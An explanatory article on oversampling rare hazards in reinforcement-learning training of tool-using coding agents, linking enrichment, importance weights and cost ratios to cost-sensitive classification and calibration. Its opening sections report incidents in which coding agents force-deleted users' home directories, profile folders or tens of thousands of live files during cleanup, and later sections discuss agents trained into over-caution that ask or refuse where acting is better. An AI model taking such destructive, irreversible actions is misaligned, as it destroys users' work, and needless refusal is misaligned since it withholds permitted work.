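# Oversampling Rare Hazards in Agent Training: Restored Frequencies or Built-In Caution

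## Why agents are trained on too many hazards, and the choice this creates

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to train agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a file system, a browser or a payment service. A few of the situations agents meet are dangerous, and developers often show an agent far more of these in training than it will meet in use. This oversampling changes what the agent learns to do. Developers can cancel the change with a statistical correction or leave it in place as a margin of caution.

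In the summer of 2026, the investor Matt Shumer gave a cleanup task on his Mac to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent reportedly misread `$HOME`, the variable for the user's home directory, and ran a forced delete on that directory, which removed most of his files before he stopped it. OpenAI's Codex lead, Thibault Sottiaux, said there had been a handful of such deletions. In most of them, he said, the model had tried to reuse `$HOME` for a temporary directory and then deleted the real home directory (statement reprinted in Willison, 2026).

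OpenAI called GPT-5.6's deletions of user files extremely rare and said they should not happen even with the protections switched off, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. An agent that trains on ordinary work will hardly ever meet the situations behind such errors, but it still has to learn about them because the errors are so harmful.

### A directory that looks like scratch data

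In a simplified version of the decision, a coding agent is tidying up after a job and is about to delete a directory full of what look like leftovers. The files are nearly always scratch data that the user wants deleted, but on rare occasions the directory holds work that exists nowhere else. The agent can delete the directory or stop and ask. The request may give no warning of the danger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) notes that an instruction as simple as "clean the folder" can mask a destructive command.

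An episode is one run through such a job, from the user's request to the agent's last step. At each step the agent receives an observation, which is all the information it has: the request, the history so far, and the output of earlier commands. It then takes an action. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026), an action is a tool call, a refusal that gives a reason and ends the episode, or a final answer. The scoring rule gives the episode a number, called the reward. The policy determines how the agent chooses actions based on observations. In practice, it is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible next steps, and training adjusts the network to raise the average reward.

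That average covers the episodes the developer supplies. The training mix is the share of each kind of situation among them. If the developer doubles the number of risky episodes, they count twice as much relative to the rest, and a different policy may then have the best average.

A hazard is a situation in which an ordinary-looking action by the agent would cause serious harm. For example, a directory of irreplaceable files whose name suggests they are temporary is a hazard, even if the agent asks before deleting them and no harm follows. A benign episode is one in which deletion is harmless. The deployment frequency of hazards is how often they occur in real use.

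One figure related to how often hazards occur is the rate at which models do damage. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, cites a rate of destructive behaviour in internal simulation from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6: 0.019%, or about one in 5,300, against 0.003% for GPT-5.5. This rate depends on both how often a hazard comes up and how often the model then does the wrong thing, so hazards in those simulations must have been at least as common as the damage, and more common if the model ever handled one correctly. The sixfold difference between the two models also suggests that the rate depends heavily on the model. One hazard in 1,000 episodes is a round number for illustration, but it is not absurd given this evidence.

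### Half a hazard per batch

In each training batch, the agent runs through several hundred episodes, the scoring rule grades them, and the algorithm updates the policy. At one hazard in 1,000 episodes, a batch of 512 contains 512 × 0.001 = 0.512 hazards on average. About 60% of batches contain none (0.999^512 ≈ 0.60), 31% contain one, and 9% contain two or more. Most updates therefore carry no information about when deletion is dangerous.

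In practice, the problem can be worse because many current methods run each task several times and compare the attempts. Agarwal and colleagues use four attempts per task, so a batch of 512 episodes covers only 128 different tasks, and 88% of batches contain no hazard at all. Even when a hazard appears, the comparison is useful only if the attempts differ. If the agent deletes the directory all four times, nothing in the batch shows that asking would have scored better.

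Frank, Mannor and Precup faced the same problem before language-model agents existed. In one experiment from *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (2008), a rare event occurred with probability 0.001 at each step, so a learner needed about 2,300 steps for a 90% chance of seeing at least one. They proposed training in a simulator where rare events happen more often. In their larger test, a simulated telecommunications network, each link failed about once in 1,460 days, and their algorithm ended up simulating a failure about once in 54 days.

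Raising the hazard rate in this way is called enrichment. Enrichment by a factor k makes the odds of hazard to benign episodes k times higher in training than in deployment. If the deployment odds are 1 to 999 and k = 100, the training odds are 100 to 999, so 100 in every 1,099 training episodes are hazard episodes.

| Enrichment factor k | Odds, hazard to benign | Hazard share of the mix | Average hazards in a batch of 512 |
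|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 1 : 999 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 : 999 | 1.0% | 5 |
| 100 | 100 : 999 | 9.1% | 47 |
| 999 | 999 : 999 | 50% | 256 |

Odds are more convenient than shares because a share cannot exceed 100%. A half-and-half mix has 500 times the deployment share of hazards but 999 times the deployment odds. For small k, the difference hardly matters.

The extra hazards need not have extra influence on training, because each episode's contribution can be multiplied by an importance weight, w. Frank and colleagues weight each rare event by its true probability divided by its simulated probability, and treat each normal step in the same way. Applied to the mix with k = 100, their formula gives every hazard a weight of 0.011 and every benign episode a weight of 1.099, so a hazard counts for one hundredth as much as a benign episode. In general, w = 1/k on hazards cancels enrichment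 by k. The 47 hazards in the batch then have a combined weight of about 0.51, which matches the average of half a hazard in an unenriched batch. Every enriched batch spreads this weight over 47 examples, whereas an unenriched batch contains either one whole hazard or none. Restoring means using importance weights so that an enriched mix counts as if it had deployment frequencies.

The 2008 paper applies only partly to agents. It covers estimating how well a fixed policy performs, not learning a better one. Its rare events also occur regardless of what the agent does, like a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. A directory of irreplaceable files fits that description well enough, since the files were there before the agent started work. The GPT-5.6 deletions fit it less well because the model had tried to redefine `$HOME` and so helped create the hazard it then encountered. Where the agent's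 behaviour affects how often hazards arise, their deployment frequency changes as the policy changes during training, and so does k.

### What a wrong decision costs

How the agent ought to act depends on costs as well as frequencies. The true cost ratio, C, is the harm of acting in a hazard divided by the loss from stopping in a benign case. Suppose a wrongly deleted directory costs the user 99 minutes more than a question would have, and an unnecessary question costs one minute. Then C is 99. (Losing a whole home directory would cost far more. The number only keeps the arithmetic simple.)

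Suppose an agent faces 100 directories that look exactly alike, one of which holds live files. Deleting them all without asking loses 99 minutes. Asking every time also loses 99 minutes, one for each harmless directory. The two choices are therefore equal when the probability of hazard is 1 in 100. This is the stopping threshold, the probability above which the agent does better to stop, ask or decline than to act. If a wrong deletion does C times as much harm as a needless question, the threshold is 1/(1 + C), so a larger C means that a smaller probability of hazard justifies asking.

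The reward function contains its own version of the cost ratio. If a developer awards +1 for a completed cleanup, 0 for stopping to ask, and −r for deleting live files, then r is the reward ratio. It can be higher or lower than C, because the developer may never have estimated C or may have set a large penalty to be safe.

Some reward schemes have no explicit penalty for harm. In the method of Agarwal and colleagues, a second language model compares attempts at the same task in pairs, and the main part of each attempt's reward is its number of wins. With four attempts, the best can lead the worst by at most three points on this part of the reward, whether the worst attempt wiped a disk or asked a pointless question. The comparisons still imply some r, but it can only slightly reflect how bad the harm was.

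The training mix matters mainly when hazardous and benign cases look alike and the agent must act on a probability. If the agent could always tell live files from scratch data, it would delete the scratch data and ask about the live files, whatever the mix. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an ambiguous case, based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. A developer had told a Claude Code agent to work on a test copy of his files and leave the originals alone. The copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. During a cleanup, the agent followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* relays another user's account, in which the agent mistook the user's profile folder for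 a misplaced backup and deleted it.

Besides deleting or asking, an agent can often reduce the ambiguity by investigating further. For example, a command that lists where links lead would have exposed the junctions. But checks take time too, and they don't remove all doubt, since a directory listing can't show whether the user has another copy.

### What the extra hazards are for

Developers oversample hazards for two reasons. The first is to give the agent enough examples to learn from, which was Frank and colleagues' only aim. In their network experiment, ordinary learning at the natural failure rate eventually reached the same estimate as their method, but much more slowly, so oversampling sped up learning without changing the result. The second reason is to make the agent more careful. A developer who has seen a model destroy someone's files may want the next version to hesitate more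 than an exact calculation would justify, and training on a high proportion of hazards pushes it in that direction.

In practice the reasons are hard to separate. OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destroying actions when they encountered user edits mid-task. It then trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. This gave the model examples of a situation that an agent working alone in a training environment would rarely encounter, and it was also plainly meant to make the model more careful. Either purpose could have led a developer to build the same simulated user.

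Enrichment can also happen without anyone choosing a value for k. Agarwal and colleagues trained on Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of about 2,000 tasks designed to provoke safety-critical decisions. It contains harmful tasks, benign tasks, and tasks that can be done safely or unsafely. Such a collection is useful because it differs from ordinary work. A developer who wanted to undo the difference would first have to estimate how often each kind of task occurs in deployment.

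The two purposes call for different weights. Once the agent has enough hazards to learn from, developers can cancel the hazards' extra influence or keep it. If they keep it, it acts like a larger penalty for harm. With enrichment k, weight w and reward ratio r, the agent in effect trains on a cost ratio of k × w × r. Setting w to 1/k restores deployment frequencies, so that any caution comes from the costs in the reward. Keeping some or all of the extra weight makes the agent stop at lower probabilities of harm than the deployment frequencies and stated costs would call for. Developers who choose this accept some over-caution, since the agent will stop, ask or refuse in cases where the true costs and frequencies favour acting.

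## Why repeating examples and raising costs lead to the same decision

In the product k × w × r, the number of hazards in training and the size of the penalty for harm are interchangeable. This is because a choice under uncertainty depends on the probability of harm multiplied by its penalty. Statisticians worked this out for classifiers, programs that sort examples into classes, long before anyone trained an agent to use tools. The same reasoning applies to whole episodes, except that the change multiplies a different quantity.

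### The stopping threshold in log-odds

Take again the directory that the coding agent cannot identify, with C at 99, and let p be the probability of a hazard given everything the agent has observed. Asking is better when the harm it avoids on average, p × 99 minutes, is larger than the time it wastes on average, (1 − p) × 1. With C in place of 99, the agent should stop when

p/(1 − p) > 1/C, which is the same condition as p > 1/(1 + C).

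The lecture slides in SLDS LMU's *Cost-Sensitive Learning* derive the same threshold from a table of four arbitrary costs, one for each combination of decision and truth. The formula uses only the difference in cost between the two decisions in each situation. Ling and Sheng (2008) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that adding a constant to both costs in the same situation changes no decision. Awarding the agent five points in every hazard episode, whether it asks or deletes, therefore does not make it more careful.

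The probability p depends on how common hazards are and on what the agent sees. Bayes' rule combines the two most simply in odds:

odds of hazard given the observation = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds before the agent looks. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the observation occurs in hazards than in benign cases. Suppose 60% of live directories contain a file edited in the past day, but only 5% of scratch directories do. A recent edit then has a likelihood ratio of 12. It raises the odds from 1:999 to 12:999, a probability of about 1.2%, and the agent should ask. If there is no recent edit, the likelihood ratio is 40/95, or 0.42, which lowers the probability to 0.04%, and the agent should delete.

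Taking logarithms turns the products into a sum. The agent should stop when

log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio) + log C > 0.

In base-10 logarithms, the directory with a recent edit scores −3.00 + 1.08 + 2.00 = 0.08, just above zero. The directory without one scores −3.00 − 0.38 + 2.00 = −1.38.

Enrichment by k adds log k to the first term, and multiplying the cost ratio by k adds log k to the third. Both changes give the same sum for any given observation, so the agent stops in exactly the same cases. With k = 100, either change adds 2 to the score, which raises the score for the directory without a recent edit from −1.38 to 0.62.

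| What the developer changes | Hazard odds | Cost ratio | Likelihood ratio needed to stop | No recent edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 : 999 | 99 | 10.1 | Delete |
| 100 times the hazards | 100 : 999 | 99 | 0.10 | Ask |
| 100 times the penalty | 1 : 999 | 9,900 | 0.10 | Ask |
| 100 times the hazards, each with weight 1/100 | counts as 1 : 999 | 99 | 10.1 | Delete |

In the two middle rows, the agent asks before deleting a directory that has a 0.04% chance of holding live files. Under the true costs, deleting it would lose the user about 0.04 minutes on average, while asking takes one minute. The agent is equally over-cautious whether the cause is extra hazards or a bigger penalty.

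The average cost of a policy depends on frequencies and costs only through their products. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) observed in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* that the problem stays the same as long as the ratio of frequency times cost for one class to frequency times cost for the other does. In the directory example, this ratio is (1 × 99)/(999 × 1), or about 0.1. In both middle rows of the table, it is about 10.

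### Altered priors and Elkan's formulas

Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone used this trade in *Classification and Regression Trees* (1984) to handle unequal costs in decision trees, which classify cases through a series of simple questions. They multiplied each class's frequency, or prior, by the cost of getting that class wrong, rescaled the results to add up to one, and then built the tree as if all errors cost the same. In the directory example, the products are 0.001 × 99 = 0.099 for hazards and 0.999 × 1 = 0.999 for benign cases, so the altered prior for hazards is 0.099/1.098, or 9.0%. A tree built with 9% hazards and equal costs should make the same decisions as one built with 0.1% hazards and a cost of 99 for harm.

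Maloof (2003), in *Learning When Data Sets are Imbalanced and When Costs are Unequal*, credits the book with connecting the mix of training examples, the prior probabilities, the costs of mistakes and the decision threshold, so that changing one is equivalent to changing another. He also points out that a developer who leaves a rare class rare and sets no costs has still implicitly assigned a low cost to mistakes on that class.

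At the other extreme, a common rule of thumb, described in the SLDS LMU slides, sets the cost ratio to the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones. With one hazard per 999 benign cases, that gives a ratio of 999, which has the same effect as a half-and-half mix with equal costs. The ratio depends only on how rare hazards are, so it would be 999 whether the agent stood to destroy a browser cache or a home directory.

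Rebalancing a training set to reflect costs was already common practice by 2001, but according to Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, nobody had published the general formula. His Theorem 1 supplies it. Call the rare, costly class positive and the common class negative. Suppose a learning algorithm produces classifiers that decide at a probability threshold t₀, usually one half, and the costs call for a threshold t. To make the classifier decide correctly, multiply the number of negative examples by

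t/(1 − t) × (1 − t₀)/t₀.

The formula follows from writing the thresholds as odds. Multiplying the number of negatives by m multiplies every example's odds of being positive by 1/m. An example exactly at the target threshold had odds of t/(1 − t) and needs new odds of t₀/(1 − t₀), so m = [t/(1 − t)] × [(1 − t₀)/t₀]. When t₀ is one half, the second factor is 1 and m is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, which is the version Ling and Sheng give. If the algorithm accepts weights, the developer can instead weight each negative example by m.

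One of Elkan's examples is a loan dataset in which approving a borrower who defaults costs 5 and rejecting one who would repay costs 1. The right threshold for rejection is a default probability of 1/(1 + 5), or one sixth, so a classifier that decides at one half needs one fifth as many repayers in its training data. If the data contain 300 defaulters and 700 repayers, the developer keeps all 300 defaulters and a random 140 of the repayers.

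In one group of 100 applicants who look alike, 20 default. This 20% default rate is above one sixth, so the bank should reject them. In the rebalanced data, the group has 20 defaulters and about 16 repayers, so 56% are defaulters and the classifier rejects them. In another group, only 10 of 100 default, so the bank should approve them. After rebalancing, that group has 10 defaulters and 18 repayers, so 36% are defaulters and the classifier approves them. Both decisions are correct, although the rebalanced percentages overstate the groups' actual default rates.

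Elkan's Theorem 2 converts one kind of percentage into the other. If p is the correct probability for an example when the share of positives is b, the correct probability when the share is b′ is

p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′).

The rule is simpler in odds than in probabilities. A group's new odds are its old odds multiplied by the new base odds and divided by the old base odds. For the group with a 20% default rate, the old odds are 1:4. Rebalancing raises the base odds fivefold, from 3:7 to 15:7, so the group's new odds are 5:4, or 56%, the same result as before.

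Developers who enrich would mostly use the formula in reverse. Suppose a classifier trains on half hazards and half benign cases, and outputs a 90% probability that a directory is live, or odds of 9 to 1. If deployment has one hazard per 999 benign cases, the real odds are 9 to 999, and the probability is 0.9%. With a cost ratio of 99, the agent should delete. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) gives a shorter formula, due to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, for cases where the developer enriches by discarding some of the negatives. It multiplies the odds by the fraction of negatives that remain.

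The conversion is exact for true probabilities, but it does not correct errors in estimated ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that converting an estimate changes the size of its error in probability but not in log-odds. Suppose the classifier reports 90% on the half-and-half mix when the right answer is 95%. After conversion, the report becomes 0.9% and the right answer 1.9%. The gap shrinks from five percentage points to one, but the odds are still wrong by a factor of 2.1, and the agent deletes a directory it should have asked about.

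Both theorems also assume that only the proportions change, so hazards and benign cases must each look the same in training as in deployment. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested what happens when they don't, using SMOTE, which balances a dataset by inventing new examples of the rare class part-way between existing ones. Correcting for the new proportions failed to bring stated probabilities back in line with observed frequencies. The average gap between the two went from 0.090 to 0.096, which is not a significant change, and on one dataset it rose from 0.035 to 0.082.

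Hazards written by a developer or a language model are more like SMOTE's synthetic examples than like random copies. If they contain more obvious warnings than real hazards do, the agent learns the wrong likelihood ratios as well as the wrong prior odds, and no single factor of k describes the effect of adding them.

### Weighting, copying and discarding examples

Zadrozny, Langford and Abe (2003) put the equivalence in a form that doesn't use probabilities of class membership. Let D(x) be how often an example x occurs, and c(x) the cost of misclassifying it. A classifier's average cost is the sum of D(x)c(x) over the examples it gets wrong. Now change the frequencies to

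D′(x) = D(x)c(x)/c̄,

where c̄ is the average of c(x) over the original examples. The classifier's error rate under D′ is the sum of D(x)c(x)/c̄ over the same wrong examples, which is its original average cost divided by a constant. The classifier that makes the fewest errors under D′ is therefore the one with the lowest cost under D.

This argument holds for every classifier, including one that outputs only a decision. Each example can also have its own cost, which suits agents better than a single cost for all hazards. Losing a home directory and losing an afternoon's notes can have different values of c(x), which become different frequencies under the theorem.

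There are several ways to produce D′ from real data, and some work better than others. The obvious one is to draw examples with replacement in proportion to their cost, so that costly ones appear many times. Ling and Sheng report that Zadrozny and colleagues found this led to overfitting, in which a classifier fits its training examples closely but does worse on new ones. A decision tree might grow a special branch for one unusual defaulter because his 99 copies look like a pattern. Many tree programs check their branches against held-back data, but copies of the same defaulter can end up on both sides of that split. Ling and Sheng left open whether preventing this overlap would solve the problem.

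Zadrozny and colleagues instead used rejection sampling, which goes through the data once and keeps each example with probability c(x)/Z, so no example appears twice. Here c(x) is the example's cost, and Z is at least as large as the highest cost. With costs of 99 and 1 and Z = 99, the procedure keeps every hazard and, on average, one in 99 benign cases. From 100,000 episodes with 100 hazards, it would keep all 100 hazards and about 1,009 benign episodes. Because a single sample discards so much data, the full method, called costing, trains several classifiers on different samples and combines them.

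Repeated hazards in agent training fall between copies and new examples. The agent makes a fresh attempt each time, so it can ask on one attempt and delete on the next. But the directory is the same, and the agent could learn to ask only about that particular path. Ten directories shown 100 times each have the same total weight and the same k as 1,000 directories shown once each, but the larger set gives the agent a much better chance of learning what live files have in common.

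Maloof tested whether the methods are interchangeable. He trained classifiers to find rooftops in overhead images, where 781 of 17,829 candidate shapes were rooftops. In one set of runs, he discarded more and more of the other shapes. In another, he trained on ten copies of each rooftop, then twenty, and so on. He compared the results with those from moving the decision threshold instead. For each setting, he measured the share of rooftops found and the share of other shapes wrongly flagged.

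For naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, the points from all three methods lay on almost the same curve. For the decision-tree program C5.0, the curves were similar but further apart. The methods therefore offer much the same trade-offs between misses and false alarms. This test supports a weaker claim than the theory makes, because the curves can coincide even if ten copies and a tenfold cost give different points on them. Maloof also noted that copying quickly makes the training set very large. For rooftops to make up 90% of the set, each rooftop example would need about 196 copies, more than 153,000 in total.

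Moving the threshold after training works less well than changing the cost ratio during training when the classifier is too simple for its task. Dmochowski and colleagues showed this with two overlapping clouds of points whose ideal boundary is a curve, and a classifier that could draw only a straight line. The best line rotated as the cost ratio changed, and the best lines at the two extremes were perpendicular. Moving the threshold shifted the original line without rotating it. Enrichment and a higher cost ratio both act during training, and they give the algorithm the same quantity to minimise however simple the classifier is.

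### From single examples to whole episodes

An agent makes many decisions in an episode, and its earlier actions affect what it sees later. The argument still works if whatever makes the episode hazardous is settled before the agent acts. Call this the context, z. In the directory example, z includes the files on the disk and whether other copies exist. The environment draws z with its deployment frequency P(z), and the policy π then runs to the end of the episode and earns a return R, the total reward. Training tries to maximise

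J(π) = Σ P(z) × E[R | z, π],

where the sum runs over contexts and E[R | z, π] is the average return of policy π in context z.

Now suppose the developer samples each context k(z) times as often, with k(z) = k for hazards and 1 for benign contexts. The new frequencies must add up to one, so each becomes k(z)P(z)/Z, where Z is the sum of k(z)P(z). The objective becomes

J′(π) = (1/Z) × Σ P(z) × E[k(z) × R | z, π].

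Apart from the constant factor 1/Z, this is the average that training at deployment frequencies would give if the developer multiplied each episode's return by k(z). With one hazard in 1,000 episodes and k = 100, Z is 1.099. Dividing every policy's score by 1.099 does not change which policy scores best. Importance weights also multiply the return, so each episode's return counts k(z) × w(z) times, and setting w = 1/k on hazards cancels the enrichment.

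The identity holds for policies of any length and complexity, because the sum does not depend on the number of steps, tool calls or observations between the start and the end. It applies to the objective that training is meant to maximise, but some current algorithms alter the returns in ways that break the equivalence.

Oversampling hazards by a factor of k multiplies the whole return of those episodes by k, while a higher penalty multiplies only the part that penalizes harm. The two are equivalent when the agent gets +1 for a completed cleanup, 0 for asking and −r for deleting live files, because the penalty is then the only nonzero return in a hazard episode. Oversampling therefore makes −r equivalent to −k × r, and the agent trains on a cost ratio of k × w × r.

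With a third option, repeating examples and raising costs can lead to different decisions. Suppose the agent can also archive the directory by moving it to a folder from which the user can recover it. The table gives the cost of each action in minutes, compared with asking.

| Action | Directory is live | Directory is scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 99 more | 1 less |
| Archive | 5 more | 0.5 less |
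| Ask | 0 | 0 |

If a directory has odds of 1 to 100 of being live, archiving is the best choice at the original costs, since it saves half a minute on each of 100 scratch directories for every five minutes it loses on a live one. Archiving remains the best choice if the developer multiplies only the deletion penalty by 100. If the developer instead shows the agent 100 times as many hazards, the five minutes lost by archiving a live directory also count 100 times. The agent then does better to ask, because archiving loses 500 minutes and saves only 50. An agent trained on a heavily enriched mix would therefore ask many questions in cases where an agent trained with a heavy deletion penalty would archive.

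Zhou and Liu (2006) describe a related problem in *On Multi-Class Cost-Sensitive Learning*. They report that rescaling classes by their costs works well with two classes but often does little when applied directly to more, and they recommend first checking whether the costs are consistent. Rescaling gives each class a single number, which cannot express costs that depend on which mistake the classifier makes. For agents, adding more hazard episodes to training is equivalent to multiplying every cost in those episodes by the same factor. But if a developer raises the cost of just one action in a hazard, there may be no training mix that has the same effect.

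### What an agent's choices cannot reveal

Two hypothetical agents can only delete or ask. One trains on 100 times the deployment odds of hazards with r = 99, and the other trains at deployment frequencies with r = 9,900. The episode identity implies that the first agent's average return under any policy is the second's divided by 1.099, so the same policy is best for both. If training finds the best policy, the agents will make the same choice about every directory. If a user sees one of them hesitate over obvious scratch data, its choices fit both the description that it expects live files everywhere and the description that it treats a lost file as a catastrophe.

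Decision theorists know this problem from the study of human choice. In the tradition of Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a person whose preferences satisfy certain conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility, with one set of probabilities and one scale of value. But *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that the probabilities are unique only if we assume that an outcome has the same value in every state of the world. The conditions on preferences do not imply this assumption, and without it infinitely many sets of probabilities fit the same choices, however many choices an observer sees.

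Herman Rubin built the ambiguity into his theory in *A Weak System of Axioms for "Rational" Behavior and the Non-separability of Utility from Prior* (1987). *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (Wechsler, 1991) explains how it arises. Rubin starts from what a person would choose from each set of options. For each state of the world, those choices determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit. Multiplying all the utilities in one state by a positive number therefore changes no choice within that state.

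When the state is uncertain, the person chooses by adding up weighted utilities across states. If the person has a probability for each state, the weight is that probability multiplied by the arbitrary unit, and the weights need not add up to one. The person's choices determine the weight but not the probability or the unit separately. For the two agents, the weight on a hazard relative to a benign case is (100/999) × 99 for one and (1/999) × 9,900 for the other, which are equal.

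Rubin compared moving from a known state to an uncertain one with moving from one decision-maker to a group. A committee that adds up its members' utilities has to decide how much weight to give each member's unit of utility, and the members' own preferences do not determine those weights. Rubin did not think this ambiguity made behaviour less coherent, since a person facing uncertainty still maximises a weighted sum. Wechsler notes that the basic axioms of Rubin's theory do not separate probability from utility, but that the theory permits extra assumptions that do.

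A developer can get additional evidence by asking an agent for a probability and grading its accuracy. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) notes that rebalancing a classifier's training data can produce the right decisions at a chosen threshold but does not give unbiased probabilities. Suppose both agents must also estimate how likely it is that a directory is live, and training adds an accuracy score that rewards honest estimates. Both would still stop and ask about the directory without a recent edit, but their estimates would differ. The agent trained with 100 times the hazards would learn to say 4%, because that is the rate in its training mix. The agent trained with 100 times the penalty for deletion would learn to say 0.04%.

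## The case for restoring deployment frequencies

The agent that trained on 100 times the hazards estimates a 4% chance of live files where the real chance is 0.04%. The agent with 100 times the penalty has the right estimate but is just as over-cautious. A developer who restores deployment frequencies can avoid both errors. They choose k according to how many hazards the agent needs to learn from, set w to 1/k, and set r to the best available estimate of C. The product k × w × r then equals that estimate regardless of the training mix, and the severity of harm is counted only once, in the reward.

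Provost, in *Machine Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets 101*, argued for the same separation in classifiers. If the costs and class frequencies are known, a simple calculation gives the right decision threshold. The number of examples to collect from each class is a separate choice that depends on how hard each class is to learn. Provost saw no reason why an evenly split training set should be best, even for an evenly split population. He had also read many studies that "solved" an imbalance by resampling without checking whether the right threshold would have been enough.

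### Reading and revising a cost

A reward ratio of 99 means that one wrong deletion is as bad as 99 needless questions. A user who has lost a week's work can object that this is too low, and the developer can change it. A training mix with 9.1% hazards doesn't specify such a trade-off on its own, because its effect depends on how common hazards are in deployment. If one directory in 1,000 is live in deployment, the mix multiplies the weight given to harm by about 100. The factor is about 10 if one in 100 is live, and about 1,000 if one in 10,000 is live.

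The mix can also change for reasons unrelated to caution. Suppose an engineer removes near-duplicate tasks, including half the hazards. Without weights, k falls from 100 to 50 and the agent's stopping threshold doubles, although nobody decided to make the agent bolder. If the training code recalculates the weights from the new mix, the threshold stays the same, though the agent has fewer hazards to learn from.

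Stated costs can be wrong too, but people can check them. Elkan found a mistake in the cost table that came with the German credit dataset, a set of loan applicants published by an earlier research project, Statlog. The table lists a cost of 0 for refusing a borrower who would have defaulted and 1 for refusing a borrower who would have repaid. These entries should be equal, because the bank's cash is the same after either refusal. The mistake does not affect which loans to approve, because the gap between approving and refusing is still 5 for a defaulter and 1 for a repayer, but it does distort the bank's total costs. Elkan compared a bank that has one customer for each of the table's four entries with a bank that has four customers who borrow and repay. Their assets differ by 8, but their costs in the table differ by only 6.

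The loss from a mistake can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, refusing a fraudulent purchase gains the bank $20 and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $5,000 purchase if it is above about 2.3%. A reward function can likewise penalize deleting files according to what they are worth. A developer using sampling alone would need a different enrichment factor for every size of loss to get the same result.

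### Estimates that serve more than one decision

An agent may use its estimate of danger for more than deciding whether to delete or ask. Suppose it has to tell the user how many of 1,000 directories with no recent edits are live. On average, fewer than one is, but an agent that has learned the 4% figure would report about 40.

The same estimate could also distort a plan. Suppose the agent can make an hour-long full backup before the cleanup. At the real frequency, deleting all 1,000 directories would lose the user about 42 minutes on average, so the backup isn't worth making. If the agent uses the 4% estimate, it would calculate an expected loss of 67 hours and wrongly conclude that the backup is worthwhile.

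Inflated estimates can also make an agent reckless. Suppose a later job is to find the live copy of a user's project and overwrite the outdated copies with it. The odds that one directory is the live copy are 1 to 20. Enrichment by 100 raises them to 5 to 1, so the agent mistakes that directory for the live copy and overwrites the real project with stale files. A heavier penalty for deleting live files would make the agent ask too often during cleanups, but it would not raise this estimate.

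The argument works only if training gives the agent a reason to form a reusable estimate of the hazard rate. If training grades only the choice between deleting and asking, nothing favours learning a rate of 4% over one of 0.04%. Oversampling hazards and raising the penalty have different effects once training also grades reports, forecasts or plans, because oversampling changes the weight of those rewards too. Even then, a language model may not carry an estimate from one task to another. The best evidence that oversampling inflates estimates comes from simpler models whose output is a probability.

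### What rebalancing does to risk estimates

Elkan derived the formula for rebalancing but advised against using it with the two kinds of classifier he studied, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. He recommended training on the data as given, then calculating each decision from the classifier's probabilities and the stated costs. His reason was that rebalancing achieves little, not that it distorts beliefs. A Bayesian classifier learns a separate model of each class, so changing the class frequencies changes only its base rates. For decision trees, he proved that class frequencies have no effect on how the tree splits the data under one particular splitting rule, and he expected similar rules to give similar results.

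Pruning, which removes branches from a finished tree, was the exception. When one class is rare, the popular program C4.5 often prunes the tree to a single node that always predicts the common class. Elkan preferred to leave the tree unpruned and smooth its probability estimates. His reasons apply only to Bayesian classifiers and trees. A neural network does not keep its base rates in a separate term, so his advice needs other support for neural networks.

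Lumley (2025), in *Horses or Zebras?*, gives a more general reason. He distinguishes two situations in which a developer might want a model to predict a rare class more often. In the first, the class is more common where the model will be used than in its training data, as zebras are when a model trained in the United States is used in the Serengeti. The developer can correct for this difference with Bayes' rule. In the second, missing a zebra is worse than mistaking a horse for one, so the penalties for the two mistakes belong in the loss function.

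In logistic regression, a simple model that outputs a probability, changing the base rate, changing the penalties and oversampling all shift the model's log-odds by a constant on average. Lumley still prefers weights to copies, because a weighted example is "one unusually-valuable zebra, not a small herd of zebra clones". Copies add no information, but they make an estimate look more reliable than it is. If six of ten live directories contain a recent edit, the estimated share is 60% with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. With 100 copies of each directory, a standard formula gives an error of 1.5 points.

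Medical researchers have measured how much rebalancing inflates risk estimates. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated datasets in which 30%, 10% or 1% of patients had the outcome. They trained logistic regression models on the original data and on data balanced to half and half by discarding common cases, copying rare ones, or generating synthetic rare ones with SMOTE. They measured each model's calibration intercept, which is the amount to add to its log-odds to make its predictions right on average. A negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high.

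Models trained on the original data had median intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03. Those trained on the balanced data had errors close to the log k that the theory predicts.

| Patients with the outcome | k needed for a half-and-half mix | Natural log of k | Median intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | 9 | 2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | 99 | 4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

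An intercept of −4.5 means the predicted odds are about 90 times too high. Balancing caused this error without improving discrimination, the ability to rank patients who have the outcome above those who don't.

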